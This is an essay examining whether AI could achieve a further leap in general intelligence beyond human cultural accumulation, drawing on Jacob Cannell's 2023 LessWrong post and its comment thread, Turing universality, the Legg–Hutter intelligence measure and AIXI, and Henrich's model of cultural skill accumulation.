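# Whether large gains in general intelligence remain beyond human cultural accumulation

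## The question and the 2023 exchange that posed it

Cultural accumulation is the build-up of knowledge and skills across generations through learning from others. A child can learn reading, arithmetic and some physics within a few years, although no one could have invented them alone in a lifetime. Other apes also learn from one another, but very little of what they learn accumulates. At some point, human ancestors became able to accumulate culture without an evident limit. This change is the cultural transition, and farming, writing, science and industry came after it.

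General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many fields, rather than in just one, such as chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine with that ability at about the human level or above. Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People tend to call a take-off fast if it lasts days, weeks or months and slow if it lasts years or decades, though the cutoffs vary by writer. When the AI safety researchers Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated take-off, they discussed Christiano's claim that a slower take-off means faster progress, because strong AI would be changing the world well before superintelligence existed.

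The dispute is about whether anything like the cultural transition can happen again. According to the ceiling view, it happens only once, and AI can speed up cultural accumulation, perhaps enormously, but cannot move beyond it to a further kind of intelligence. According to the further-gains view, other large, broad increases in intelligence are still possible, for instance through bigger working memory or through minds that can copy and rewrite themselves. People who expect a sudden jump in AI ability often cite the human jump as a precedent. If the human jump was of a kind that cannot recur, it is much weaker evidence for their prediction.

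The argument goes back to a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI able to improve its own design could pull far ahead of the rest of the world in a short time. He pointed to the human brain, a fairly modest reworking of an ape's, which had given one species control of the planet. Hanson answered that growth had come from many innovations spreading among many people. He too saw sharp breaks in growth, at the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and he thought another might well come, but across a whole economy rather than inside one machine. So Hanson rejected a fast, local take-off without believing that the big changes were over, and people have confused those two issues ever since.

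### Cannell's post

In April 2023, Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in neuroscience and computer hardware, posted *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. "Foom" is slang for the fastest kind of take-off. Cannell defines it as an AI going from the ability of one human to that of human civilization in days or hours, and then disempowering humanity. He thinks this is possible but unlikely.

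Most of the post is an engineering argument. An AI's capability depends on how much it gets from each unit of computing, how much computing it gets from each joule or dollar, and how many joules or dollars it has. A sudden leap of many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) has to come from one or more of these factors, and Cannell argues that brains are already efficient enough to leave little room for one. One commenter objected that if brains are already close to the best available trade-offs and progress is smooth, humans should not have been able to leap ahead of other animals either, yet they did. Another reader replied that the post does distinguish the human case from the AI case, in a short passage about culture near its end. The argument depends heavily on that passage, because without it the engineering would seem to rule out the human leap too.

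In the passage Cannell grants that a foom has occurred once, and that "it was us". He attributes it to language, which joined brains together into families, tribes, nations and civilizations, rather than to any new feature of the brain. Human brains, on his account, are ordinary primate brains, somewhat larger and trained for longer, and humans without culture are not much smarter than apes. He calls the joining of brains a metasystem transition, a term from cybernetics for separate systems combining into one of a higher order. He writes that this transition "only happens once", because being programmable by language has no further levels.

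He also thinks AI will join the existing process rather than start a new one, because developers train AI systems on the written record of human thought, which makes them, in his phrase, distilled human minds. A commenter doubted that this would last and asked what had become of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward instead of by imitating examples, so it need not inherit its ideas from anyone.

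The core of the argument is clearest as a claim about a scaling relation, the rule that links a mind's or a group's capability to its inputs. Cannell gives it in words; a simple version in symbols runs as follows. Let *L* be the experience of one lifetime, which he puts at about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. For an animal that learns alone, the experience it can draw on is

*E* = *L*

and when the animal dies the whole of it is lost. Now let *N* be the number of other people, living and dead, whose experience feeds the common stock, and let *s* be the share of that experience which language manages to carry to a newcomer. Then

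*E* = *L* + *s* × *N* × *L*

The quantity that is constant in the upper formula grows with population and time in the lower one. A bigger brain makes better use of a given *E* but does not turn the upper formula into the lower one, so Cannell puts culture in a separate class from brain size.

He still expects "enormous transformation" from just two differences between AI systems and people. AI systems can run much faster, and they need not die, so they can keep absorbing knowledge indefinitely. In a comment collected in *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, he agrees that a massive advance is possible, mostly in raw speed. He estimates that the solar energy falling on the Sahara, about 10¹⁶ watts, would support trillions of brain-sized AIs running at a thousand times human pace. Even one trillion such minds would live through 10¹⁵ years of experience in each calendar year, over 100,000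 times as much as eight billion people. By the scaling relation above, such a world would accumulate knowledge at an unprecedented rate. This is compatible with the ceiling view, which limits the kind of process rather than its speed, because the process would still be of the same kind.

### The comment thread

One reader asked why the transition should happen only once. Cannell answered with two distinctions. The first is between neural networks that train for a lifetime and die and those that also share their knowledge before dying. The second is between computing systems that can simulate every other system and those that cannot. He wrote that there are no further levels in either case. The second distinction rests on universality, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

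A commenter soon challenged the contrast between sharing and not sharing knowledge, pointing out that sharing comes in degrees. Humans do not pass on all they know. When a great scientist or engineer dies, much of their intuition and skill is lost, because only what they could put into words survives. An AI that could copy its mind would share much more, and one that could merge minds would share more still.

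Cannell conceded that the transition was gradual, through early language, writing, printing, computers and the internet. But he held that it would be nearly complete by the time AGI arrived, because people have already written down the most important part of what they know. He added that copying learned knowledge might become harder, because the most energy-efficient chips would store it in analogue circuits that are awkward to read out. One respondent listed several workarounds and guessed that a few hundred engineers could solve the problem in a few years, and Cannell largely agreed.

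In the formula, the commenter was talking about *s*. Suppose, for illustration, that a newcomer can draw on 1,000 other people and that language carries 1% of what each has learned. The newcomer then gains ten extra lifetimes of learning. If copying carried everything, the gain would be 1,000 lifetimes. Much of that would be repetition, because people's lives resemble each other, so the real benefit would be smaller than a hundredfold. The result might still be very large, even though the form of the relation hasn't changed. That depends on how much valuable knowledge never gets written down. Cannell thinks there isn't much and his critic thinks there is a great deal, but neither offered a measurement.

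Another commenter disputed "once" on historical grounds. People had fire, stone tools and probably language for a very long time before farming, and then a few new habits of thought in Renaissance Europe seem to have put the world on a different growth path. If small changes in ideas could do that, small improvements in the minds that produce ideas might do it again. Cannell replied that these later improvements took place outside human brains, in writing, printing and machines. The commenter accepted this but thought it changed little, because a modest gain in the underlying minds could still speed up technology enormously, and the technology could then improve the minds.

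Nathan Helm-Burger agreed that the number of levels is limited, but thought that one or two remained above cultural learning, such as adding capacity to a mature brain or rewiring it on a large scale. A sceptical commenter added self-reprogramming and testing altered pieces of one's own code, and asked why Cannell was so confident that none of these was major.

The most careful part of the thread is an exchange between this sceptic and a reader who defended the post. The sceptic observed that scientific method and mathematical ideas also seem to make people qualitatively more intelligent. The defender replied that all such advances depend on the original cultural transition, so it is reasonable to treat that one as special. The sceptic did not much care which changes counted as special, and thought the practical question was how much more intelligence could be packed into a given amount of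 computing, and how soon. The sceptic saw the cultural transition as one large, broad increase in intelligence, thought there might be others, and asked whether more memory would not also be a sort of increase in universality.

The defender admitted that the notion of a transition to universality was vague and tried redefining it as the change by which human ancestors became able to accumulate innovations. This gave them, as a group, a "meta-ability", an ability to gain new abilities. Many particular abilities remain to be gained, but "there may not be any further meta-abilities to obtain". The sceptic saw no real distinction between the two kinds of ability. A larger skull would raise the rate at which people invent and combine new abilities, and a good mathematical idea speeds up a whole range of searches, so both also act on the meta level.

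Cannell then used the scaling relation to argue that a larger brain soon meets diminishing returns if its owner has only 10⁹ seconds of experience to learn from. Language replaced that fixed amount of experience with one that grows with population over time, which he called a shift to a new scaling equation. The sceptic replied that more working memory would let a mind hold problems that do not fit into any human head, and that experience is not so scarce anyway, because a mind can generate unlimited material for itself by doing mathematics. The sceptic's most important objection was that Cannell had still not argued why there could not be further shifts that change the scaling equation.

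He did not meet it in the thread. The defender replied once more that none of the later advances would have been possible without the original one, and that AGI would speed up cultural accumulation without leaving it behind. The defender then left the discussion for lack of time to make a full case.

The objection seems right as far as it goes. Everything later depends on the cultural transition, but that shows only that the transition was necessary. All animal life depends on cells, yet nervous systems were still a change of a new kind. Cannell's argument about skulls establishes that enlarging a brain is not by itself another transition of the same sort, which is a narrower claim than the ceiling view. But the sceptic's position also has a gap. It is easy to list things that might change the scaling relation, but nobody in the thread showed that any of them would change its form instead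 of raising one of its inputs. On Cannell's account, the history of life on Earth offers one example of such a shift, which is too few to tell us much about how many are possible.

### Kind, amount and speed

The thread runs together three questions that can have quite different answers.

The claim that it "only happens once" rules out another change in kind, and the scaling relation gives that term a fairly definite meaning. A change in kind would alter the form of the relation, as culture did when it turned a constant into something that grows with population. More people, faster thought and fuller copying raise the inputs without changing the form. Some cases are still unclear under this test. Merged minds, for example, could be described either as the limit of perfect sharing or as the end of separate minds that could share anything. Commenters on both sides sensed this vagueness, which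 is partly why the word "qualitative" helped them so little.

The question of headroom is how much more capability is possible without a change in kind, or how far present performance is from the best possible. A person can hold the ceiling view and still think the headroom is vast, as Cannell's Saharan trillions show. The sceptic's remark about packing more intelligence into a given amount of computing also concerns headroom, and it would still be a good one even if the cultural transition were unique.

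Estimates of how fast a take-off could come varied widely in the 2023 thread. Cannell argued against a take-off within hours or days. One commenter expected a hundredfold improvement, give or take a factor of ten, over six to twelve months, mostly from better software. Another preferred the economic modelling of the researcher Tom Davidson and thought going from 20% automation to full automation might take a few years. Cannell's favourite guide to the near future was a growth model by the economist David Roodman, in which, as Cannell described it, growth accelerates without limit in 2047. He also listed four signs that would make him take a foom more seriously: human-level performance at the low end of his computing estimates, breakthroughs in spreading training across many sites, a freer market in AI chips, and an acceleration of Moore's law, the long-run trend towards denser chips. These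 signs bear on the speed of a take-off, but none would show that a further kind of intelligence exists, so speed alone would not settle whether the ceiling view is right.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence." In *Two Contrasting Models of "Intelligence" and Future Growth*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2022) distinguishes individual cognitive ability, meaning the memory and reasoning of a single mind, from the broader ability to achieve goals. He compares two models of growth. In the first, individual cognitive ability is the main bottleneck, so raising it improves nearly everything else. In the second, it is one input among many, along with tools, stored knowledge, institutions and materials, and shortages of these soon limit the gains from raising it alone. Vinding favours the second model.

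His distinction clarifies much of the thread. The sceptic's points about skull size and working memory concern individual cognitive ability. Cannell switches between the two senses. His remark that humans without culture are not much smarter than apes concerns individuals, but his technical measure of intelligence, roughly how much an agent's choices now determine what it will observe later, concerns the power to steer the world. A civilization can score very high on that measure while its members have the brains of hunter-gatherers. Vinding's many-input model is consistent with the ceiling view but does not imply it. A new way for minds to pool what they know would increase the power to steer the world, even if no single mind became cleverer.

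The two views lead to different expectations about evidence, but these often differ only in degree, and either side could accommodate a surprising result.

| Kind of evidence | If the ceiling view is right | If the further-gains view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Beyond universality, minds differ only in speed, memory and knowledge | Universal systems can still differ hugely in what they achieve with limited time and memory |
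| Models of culture | AI raises the inputs and leaves the form of the scaling relation alone | Some possible changes to minds alter the form itself |
| Evolution and experiment | The human advantage over apes lies mostly in learning from others | Individual ability also made a large difference, or the advantage came in several separate steps |
| Differences among people | Ability levels off near the top, and training explains much of the rest | Small differences between brains produce large, broad differences in achievement, with no plateau in sight |
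| Economic history | Later accelerations continue the one transition | Later breaks in growth are new transitions, and more can follow |
| Engineering estimates | Brains are close to the best practical designs, so gains need more resources | Much better designs exist and are within reach |
| AI systems | Machines pass humans in small, closed worlds; elsewhere they extend human knowledge at a pace that follows from their computing and experience | Machines pass the human record across many fields by methods of their own, and groups of them gain more than their added numbers and speed explain |

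## What universality and formal definitions of intelligence imply

Cannell's claim that no similar transition will follow the cultural one relies on a result from 1936. The mathematician Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape, one square at a time, by following a short table of rules. He proved that a single such machine can do the work of all the others. If someone writes another machine's rule table on its tape, it will imitate that machine step by step. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. An ordinary laptop is universal except that its memory is finite, so it can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough additional storage and time.

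Universality implies a ceiling on minds only under three further assumptions. The first is that a computer can simulate minds. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) explicitly assumes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a Turing machine could compute everything in nature, including human minds. The second is that people are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk doing sums with pencil and paper, and anyone who can read can follow a rule table, so a person with unlimited paper and patience could do what the machine does. Language matters here because nobody can explain a rule table to a chimpanzee. The third is that one mind is higher in kind than another only if it can compute something the other cannot. If all three assumptions are true, no mind can be higher in kind than a literate human's, because a person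 could eventually work out anything a superintelligent machine could.

The doubtful part is the test for being higher in kind. A home computer from 1980 was universal, if we again ignore its finite memory. So is the Game of Life, an endless grid of squares that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Neither has ever learned a language or made a discovery. If people and the Game of Life are on the same level, things on one level can differ enormously, and proving that no level is higher does very little to limit how much better than people a machine might be.

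Simulation also takes a lot of computation. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ basic operations per second. A clerk doing one operation a second would need at least 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years, to simulate one second of another person's thinking, and would not understand the thought they had simulated.

### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, has a stronger version of the argument that avoids the trouble with the Game of Life. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he agrees that ordinary computers are universal but says they lack people's ability to create explanations, meaning accounts of what exists and of how and why it behaves as it does. He calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any being could understand.

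Deutsch thinks that systems often jump from limited to universal through a small change. Some ancient numerals could only express numbers up to a certain size until a modest revision allowed people to write any number. He believes our ancestors' ability to explain things made a similar jump. If a superior being could understand a truth that we couldn't only because we lacked speed or memory, computers could supply both. If we lacked something else, part of the world would be permanently closed to human explanation, and Deutsch considers believing that no better than believing in the supernatural. In his view, an AI that could explain things would therefore be a person in the same sense as we are, though perhaps a quicker one.

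Turing's universality has an exact definition and a proof, but nobody has supplied either for explanatory universality. The evidence for it is mostly the record of what people have explained, from starlight to heredity. That record would look the same if some explanations were beyond us, because we would have no list of the ones we had missed. The comparison with the supernatural doesn't settle the question either, since a dog cannot understand the tides and that doesn't make them magical. Deutsch would answer that dogs don't explain anything, so they haven't made the jump to universality. That answer is consistent, but it assumes that there is only one jump, which is the point in dispute.

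Relying on computers to make up for missing speed and memory also weakens the claim that people can understand everything. Hutter considers human brains with computers attached, and expects the artificial part to do more and more of the work until the biological part becomes superfluous. If a computer holds an entire explanation and its owner can inspect only a page at a time, it's debatable whether the owner understands it. Someone who expects further gains in intelligence has no reason to deny that people could understand everything if they had unlimited machinery.

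### What a small memory costs

Suppose someone has forty weights and wants to know whether any group of them adds up to exactly a given total. The simplest method is to try every group. Each weight is either in or out, so there are 2⁴⁰ groups, or about 1.1 trillion. This method needs hardly any memory, because it only has to keep track of one group and its total at a time. At a thousand groups a second, the search could take 35 years.

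A mind with more memory can split the weights into two sets of twenty, each with only 2²⁰ possible groups, or about a million. It calculates every total for the first set and stores them in an index. Then, for each total from the second set, it looks up the number that would bring the sum to the target. This takes about 2.1 million steps, or 35 minutes at the same thousand steps a second. With sixty weights, checking every group would take about 37 million years, while the index method would take 25 days but have to store around a billion totals. Cleverer methods need less storage, but every known method is far slower when there is room for only a handful of numbers. Both checking every group and using an index are certain to find the answer eventually, so the problem counts as solvable either way under the theory of universality.

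People can write the totals down, which helps a lot. If looking up an entry in a ledger took twenty seconds, a million look-ups would take eight months of unbroken work instead of 35 years. Writing makes up for much of what a small memory loses, which is a point in favour of the ceiling view. But eight months is still ten thousand times as long as 35 minutes. Paper probably helps less with problems that require considering many parts at once, and nobody knows how much of science is like that.

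Hutter concluded that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence, which matters because a defender of the ceiling might argue that the gains are only in speed. If a mind and its surroundings both run a thousand times faster, nothing changes from the inside. If only the mind speeds up, it can think more between observations, and its decisions should improve, at least until it has extracted everything useful from limited information. An outside observer would see better decisions as well as quicker ones. Hutter still thinks that humans are more intelligent than dogs and not merely faster.

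Even if generality is all-or-nothing, that alone doesn't tell us how much a system can improve after becoming general. One of Cannell's critics held in 2023 that a learning system either has or has not picked up a fully general way of thinking, but that larger systems have room to learn more sophisticated methods. Humans needed thousands of years after becoming general to build up their knowledge. A machine that became general now would find that knowledge already written down, so it could advance much faster than we did. Cannell disagreed about the threshold, because he thinks that many animals are already generally intelligent.

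### The Legg–Hutter measure

Universality does not distinguish between minds that all have it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a finer measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then express this definition mathematically.

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it interacts with. The environment also returns a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

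The formula is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in *E*

and the symbols mean the following:

- *Υ* (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.
- *π* (pi) is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* (mu) is one environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
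- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. (It has nothing to do with the *E* for experience in the scaling relation.)
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
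- Σ means that the results for all the environments are to be added together.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, but Legg and Hutter point out that a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 next. Under their weighting, agents that generally favor simple explanations score higher.

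IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and the machine is useless in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards does better. Legg and Hutter then improve it. If the program remembers the last two steps instead of one, it can master a game that rewards alternating between two moves. If it also plans two steps ahead, it will give up a small reward for resting at the bottom of a playground slide and climb up for the larger reward of sliding down. Each improvement raises the score, so more memory and foresight count as more intelligence by this measure, even though neither moves the program up a level of universality.

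However, the measure ignores how much computation an agent uses. The agent and the environment take turns, so a machine that thinks for a million years before each move scores the same as one that makes identical moves in a second. Legg and Hutter left out resource limits on purpose, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They treat intelligence per unit of computing as a separate but important matter.

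This partly supports the argument from universality. A patient clerk who carried out a brilliant machine's program would get exactly the machine's score. In principle, people can reach any score that a computer program can, but only if somebody gives them the program, and finding it is most of the difficulty.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. Before each action, AIXI estimates how likely each environment in *E* is to be the real one, based on its simplicity and everything observed so far. It then considers all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment, and the sums over possible futures would be too large to compute anyway. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that even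 an ordinary agent can be scored only asymptotically, meaning that a calculation can approach the true score but no one can confirm that it has reached it. Still, AIXI precisely describes a perfect agent, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the theory behind it as the endpoint of machine intelligence.

### How far people are from the maximum

If AIXI has the top score, then intelligence in this sense has an upper bound. Hutter concluded in a 2012 paper that this doesn't necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion, though it seems to at first sight.

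In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, an intelligence explosion would be impossible because perfect play is easy to learn. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but that search is far too big for any practical machine, so players can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it. The real world is vastly richer than chess. Hutter thinks the scale of intelligence in the real world may have no top, but he doesn't think the world's richness proves this.

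Hutter also shows that whether growth looks explosive depends on the choice of scale. Let *I* be the skill of a chess program, with 1 as perfect play. If *I* rises steadily to 1, there is no explosion. But if we measure the same program, making the same moves, by 1/(1 − *I*), it scores 10 when *I* is 0.9 and 100 when *I* is 0.99, and its score grows without bound as *I* approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, but adds that a tiny advantage near the top might be decisive for survival or power, as a split second can be in a race. He admits that the analogy is weak, but it seems right that small gains near the upper limit of a score can still have large effects.

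A proof that intelligence has a maximum doesn't show how far below it humans are. Sprinters can't exceed the speed of light, but we need to know how fast they run to see how far they are from that limit. Nobody has the equivalent figure for human intelligence. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but were unsure about complex ones, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. They wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might compare well with people. Hutter later wrote that he doubted people were already close to the best possible at achieving their goals, though he could not rule it out. He saw no good argument that humans are near the top even of what biology could produce.

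Progress could also stop well below the theoretical limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes several kinds of ceiling and warns against assuming that self-improving AI would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. Two intelligence explosions could end at different levels. AIXI doesn't show where these lower ceilings are, so a defender of the ceiling view could accept that the perfect agent is far above us and still argue that no agent that can be built would be.

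*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) uses another definition, ranking idealised machines by certain mathematical truths that they know. Under its assumptions, no machine could design a more intelligent one by itself. Roughly, a designer that knew the new machine's code, and knew that the machine was mathematically truthful, could already derive everything the new machine would know. This argument for a ceiling is weaker for real AI systems, because developers can read a system's code without knowing whether its conclusions will be true, and deriving something in principle can take far too long in practice. The paper also allows that designers working together might avoid the limit.

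### One quantity or many

All of this assumes that intelligence is one quantity that can go up or down. Robin Hanson mocked this assumption in a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagined someone who discovers a general theory of betterness, uses it to improve first themselves and then the theory, and soon makes everything better. The story is absurd because better jokes and better businesses have no common ingredient that anyone could increase. Hanson suspects that people telling stories about AI often make a similar mistake, treating "intelligence" as the cause of being better at mental tasks when it is only a name for being better at them.

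In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*), Robin Hanson said that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. He said that most of the value of tools in industry comes from the more specific ones, and that he sees no reason why minds should be different. Examples of single large innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance could change his view, he said, and especially evidence of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates.

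The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a similar case more precisely in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they deny that performance on different tasks can be combined into a single score without arbitrary choices. Suppose we list every type of task, give each one a weight and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Someone else could choose equally plausible weights and get a very different number. Without a single scale, it also makes no sense to say that intelligence itself is growing exponentially.

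Legg and Hutter choose the weights by simplicity, giving more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions, because changing the language can add a fixed number of bits to a description. Legg and Hutter consider this number small for any reasonable choice of language, but each added bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes it by a factor of about a million.

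Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and poor at others, with errors that few people would make. They conclude that neither a bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has general intelligence.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disputes about AI to a disagreement about what intelligence is. Realists believe that it is a single, universal capacity and that we can rank systems by how well they approximate it. Pluralists believe that it is many separate capacities, each tied to the setting in which it developed. Desert ants, for instance, find their way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works very well there but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks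 are more useful. Pluralists conclude that no way of navigating is best in general.

Realists reply that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a good path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that only an outside observer sees one problem here. Realists also point out that physics has universal laws even though complicated things emerge from them. Pluralists respond that intelligence may not have universal building blocks. But Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralists count every successful way of coping with an environment as intelligence, the word applies to any species that has survived and no longer explains anything.

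I think realists have a better reply available, one that doesn't require a perfect scale.

If one system does better than another at practically everything, almost any weighting of tasks will rank it higher. This is probably why few people hesitate to call humans more intelligent than dogs, even though dogs are better at following a scent. Realists can also point out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI models. The realist reply is weaker for systems with mixed strengths and weaknesses, because their ranking depends on which tasks we care about.

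Pluralism gives the ceiling view limited support. If intelligence is many different abilities, there is no single scale on which a machine could be ten times as intelligent as a person, or on which people could have reached the top. Each ability would have its own limit, and people could be close to some limits and very far from others. Pluralism doesn't affect the claim that culture changed the form of the scaling relation, because that claim is about how much experience a mind can draw on and doesn't depend on a unit of intelligence.

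## Models of cultural accumulation and changes that could alter them

In Cannell's scaling relation, culture gives each newcomer a growing store of experience. The relation leaves out how well newcomers learn from that store and whether anyone improves on it. Knowledge can shrink if newcomers learn poorly and no one makes improvements. For example, if each generation of canoe builders is slightly worse than its teachers, people will eventually stop going to sea, even after centuries of boat building.

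In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled when skills grow and when they decay. He wanted to explain why Tasmanians lost skills after rising seas cut them off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of those and hundreds more. Archaeologists have found bone tools in Tasmania from 18,000 years ago, but they become rarer and cruder from about 8,000 years ago and then disappear. Henrich assumed that the islanders were as clever as anyone else and proposed that there were too few of them to maintain the hardest skills.

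### Henrich's model

Imagine a group of people who differ in some skill, such as making nets. Each newcomer tries to copy the most skilled person, and usually does a bit worse. Three quantities determine what happens next:

- α (alpha) is the typical shortfall, or how far most copies fall below the original. It is large for skills that are hard to learn by watching.
- β (beta) is the spread, or how much the copies differ from one another. Thanks to this spread, a few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or a useful mistake.
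- *N* is the number of people in the pool of learners. It can be much larger than a village if villages mix. For Tasmania, Henrich started from 4,000 inhabitants and arrived at about 800, after allowing for men and women learning different skills and leaving out children and older people.

Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extremes such as the highest flood of the year. The average skill is 0.577β above the most common value. The best of *N* people is, on average, β × ln *N* above the average skill, where ln is the natural logarithm.

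The change in average skill from one generation to the next therefore has two parts. Learners aim at the best person instead of an average one, which raises their target by β ln *N*. Their copies then fall short of the target by α − 0.577β on average. Putting the two together gives

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The skill holds steady when the right-hand side is zero. Solving for *N* gives the critical population:

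*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is seven times β, the critical population is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. A larger group will get better at the skill over time and a smaller one will lose it, even if everyone's natural ability stays the same. A harder skill with a ratio of 8 needs about 1,670 learners, so a population of 4,000 would keep it but one of 800 would slowly lose it. An easier skill with a ratio of 5 needs only about 83. This fits the Tasmanian record, in which stone tools became slightly finer while bone tools vanished.

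The table starts from a population of 1,000 and changes a few things. The values are only illustrative.

| Case | α | β | *N* | Gain per generation | Critical population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.49 | 616 |
| Ten times as many people | 7 | 1 | 10,000 | 2.79 | 616 |
| Better channel, so less gets lost | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.49 | 83 |
| Smarter learners, who lose less and discover more | 6 | 1.25 | 1,000 | 3.36 | 68 |

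Population has little effect here because it enters only through its logarithm. Ten times as many people add 2.3β to the gain in each generation, and so would lowering α from 7 to 4.7. In Cannell's relation, experience grows in direct proportion to the number of people. The two differ because Henrich's learners all copy one person, so the discoveries of the other 999 are lost. Real cultures combine discoveries from many people, so Henrich's logarithm understates the effect of population. But his formula still weakens Cannell's contrast between a larger skull and a larger culture, because once people can learn from one another, modestly better learners may add as much as a huge increase in their number.

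The critical population is also a problem for the idea that a change in kind must alter the form of the scaling relation. Many animals copy one another a little, and in Henrich's model such a species could go from losing skills to accumulating them because α fell slightly or *N* rose slightly, with no change in the formula. He suggests that Neanderthals may have had simpler technology than modern humans because they lived in smaller or less sociable groups. On this reading, the cultural transition could have happened when a constant crossed a threshold.

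A defender of the ceiling view could accept this and still argue that it happens only once, since skills either accumulate or they don't. That seems a better argument for "once" than Cannell's, but it depends on the formula having only one threshold, and Henrich left out several factors that might create others.

Some of the model's assumptions matter more than others. The philosopher Krist Vaesen tested the model under different assumptions and found that it largely held up. But Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) showed in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that population size matters much less if complexity is defined differently. Researchers also disagree about whether population size explains the archaeological record.

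### The cost of learning what others already know

In Henrich's model, skill can rise forever at a steady rate. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, pointed out that the more knowledge a culture accumulates, the longer each generation needs to learn it. Eventually people might spend so much time learning what is already known that they have none left to add to it. When he made learning take more effort as complexity rose in his models, complexity reached an upper limit. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* describes a similar constraint, in which each simulated person has a fixed amount of effort to spend on copying and inventing, and can copy only one level of complexity at a time. When they die, a newcomer who knows nothing takes their place.

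Suppose that α in Henrich's formula rises with skill, so that it equals 2 plus one hundredth of the current skill level. If β is 1 and there are 1,000 learners, skill stops rising at a level of about 550. Each tenfold increase in the number of learners raises this limit by only about 230, to about 780 with 10,000 learners and about 1,010 with 100,000.

Nobody knows whether human culture has such a ceiling. If it does, people have delayed reaching it by specialising and by writing textbooks that teach in a term what took a century to discover. Removing the ceiling would then be a strong candidate for a second transition, because progress that would otherwise have stopped could continue, as it did when our ancestors began to accumulate culture.

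### Copying a trained mind

An AI model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies the weights onto a suitable machine gets a second model with the same knowledge.

Henrich notes that if learners copied perfectly, α and β in his model would both be zero, and the formula then gives a gain of zero. Learners would lose nothing but would not improve, because he treats useful copying mistakes as the source of new ideas.

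Digital minds could avoid this by copying and learning at separate times. Suppose that *N* identical copies each study something for a while. They typically improve by an amount *g*, with a spread of σ (sigma), and then everyone becomes a copy of the best one. By the same reasoning as before,

gain per round = *g* + σ(0.577 + ln *N*)

This has the same form as Henrich's formula, but with a gain of *g* in place of the loss of α. There is no longer a critical population, because even a single learner improves. Henrich considered whether individual learning might outweigh copying losses, but thought this realistic only for very simple skills. By the test of form, then, copying changes only a constant, although it turns a loss into a gain. This fits Cannell's answer that copying would add little to what people have already written down.

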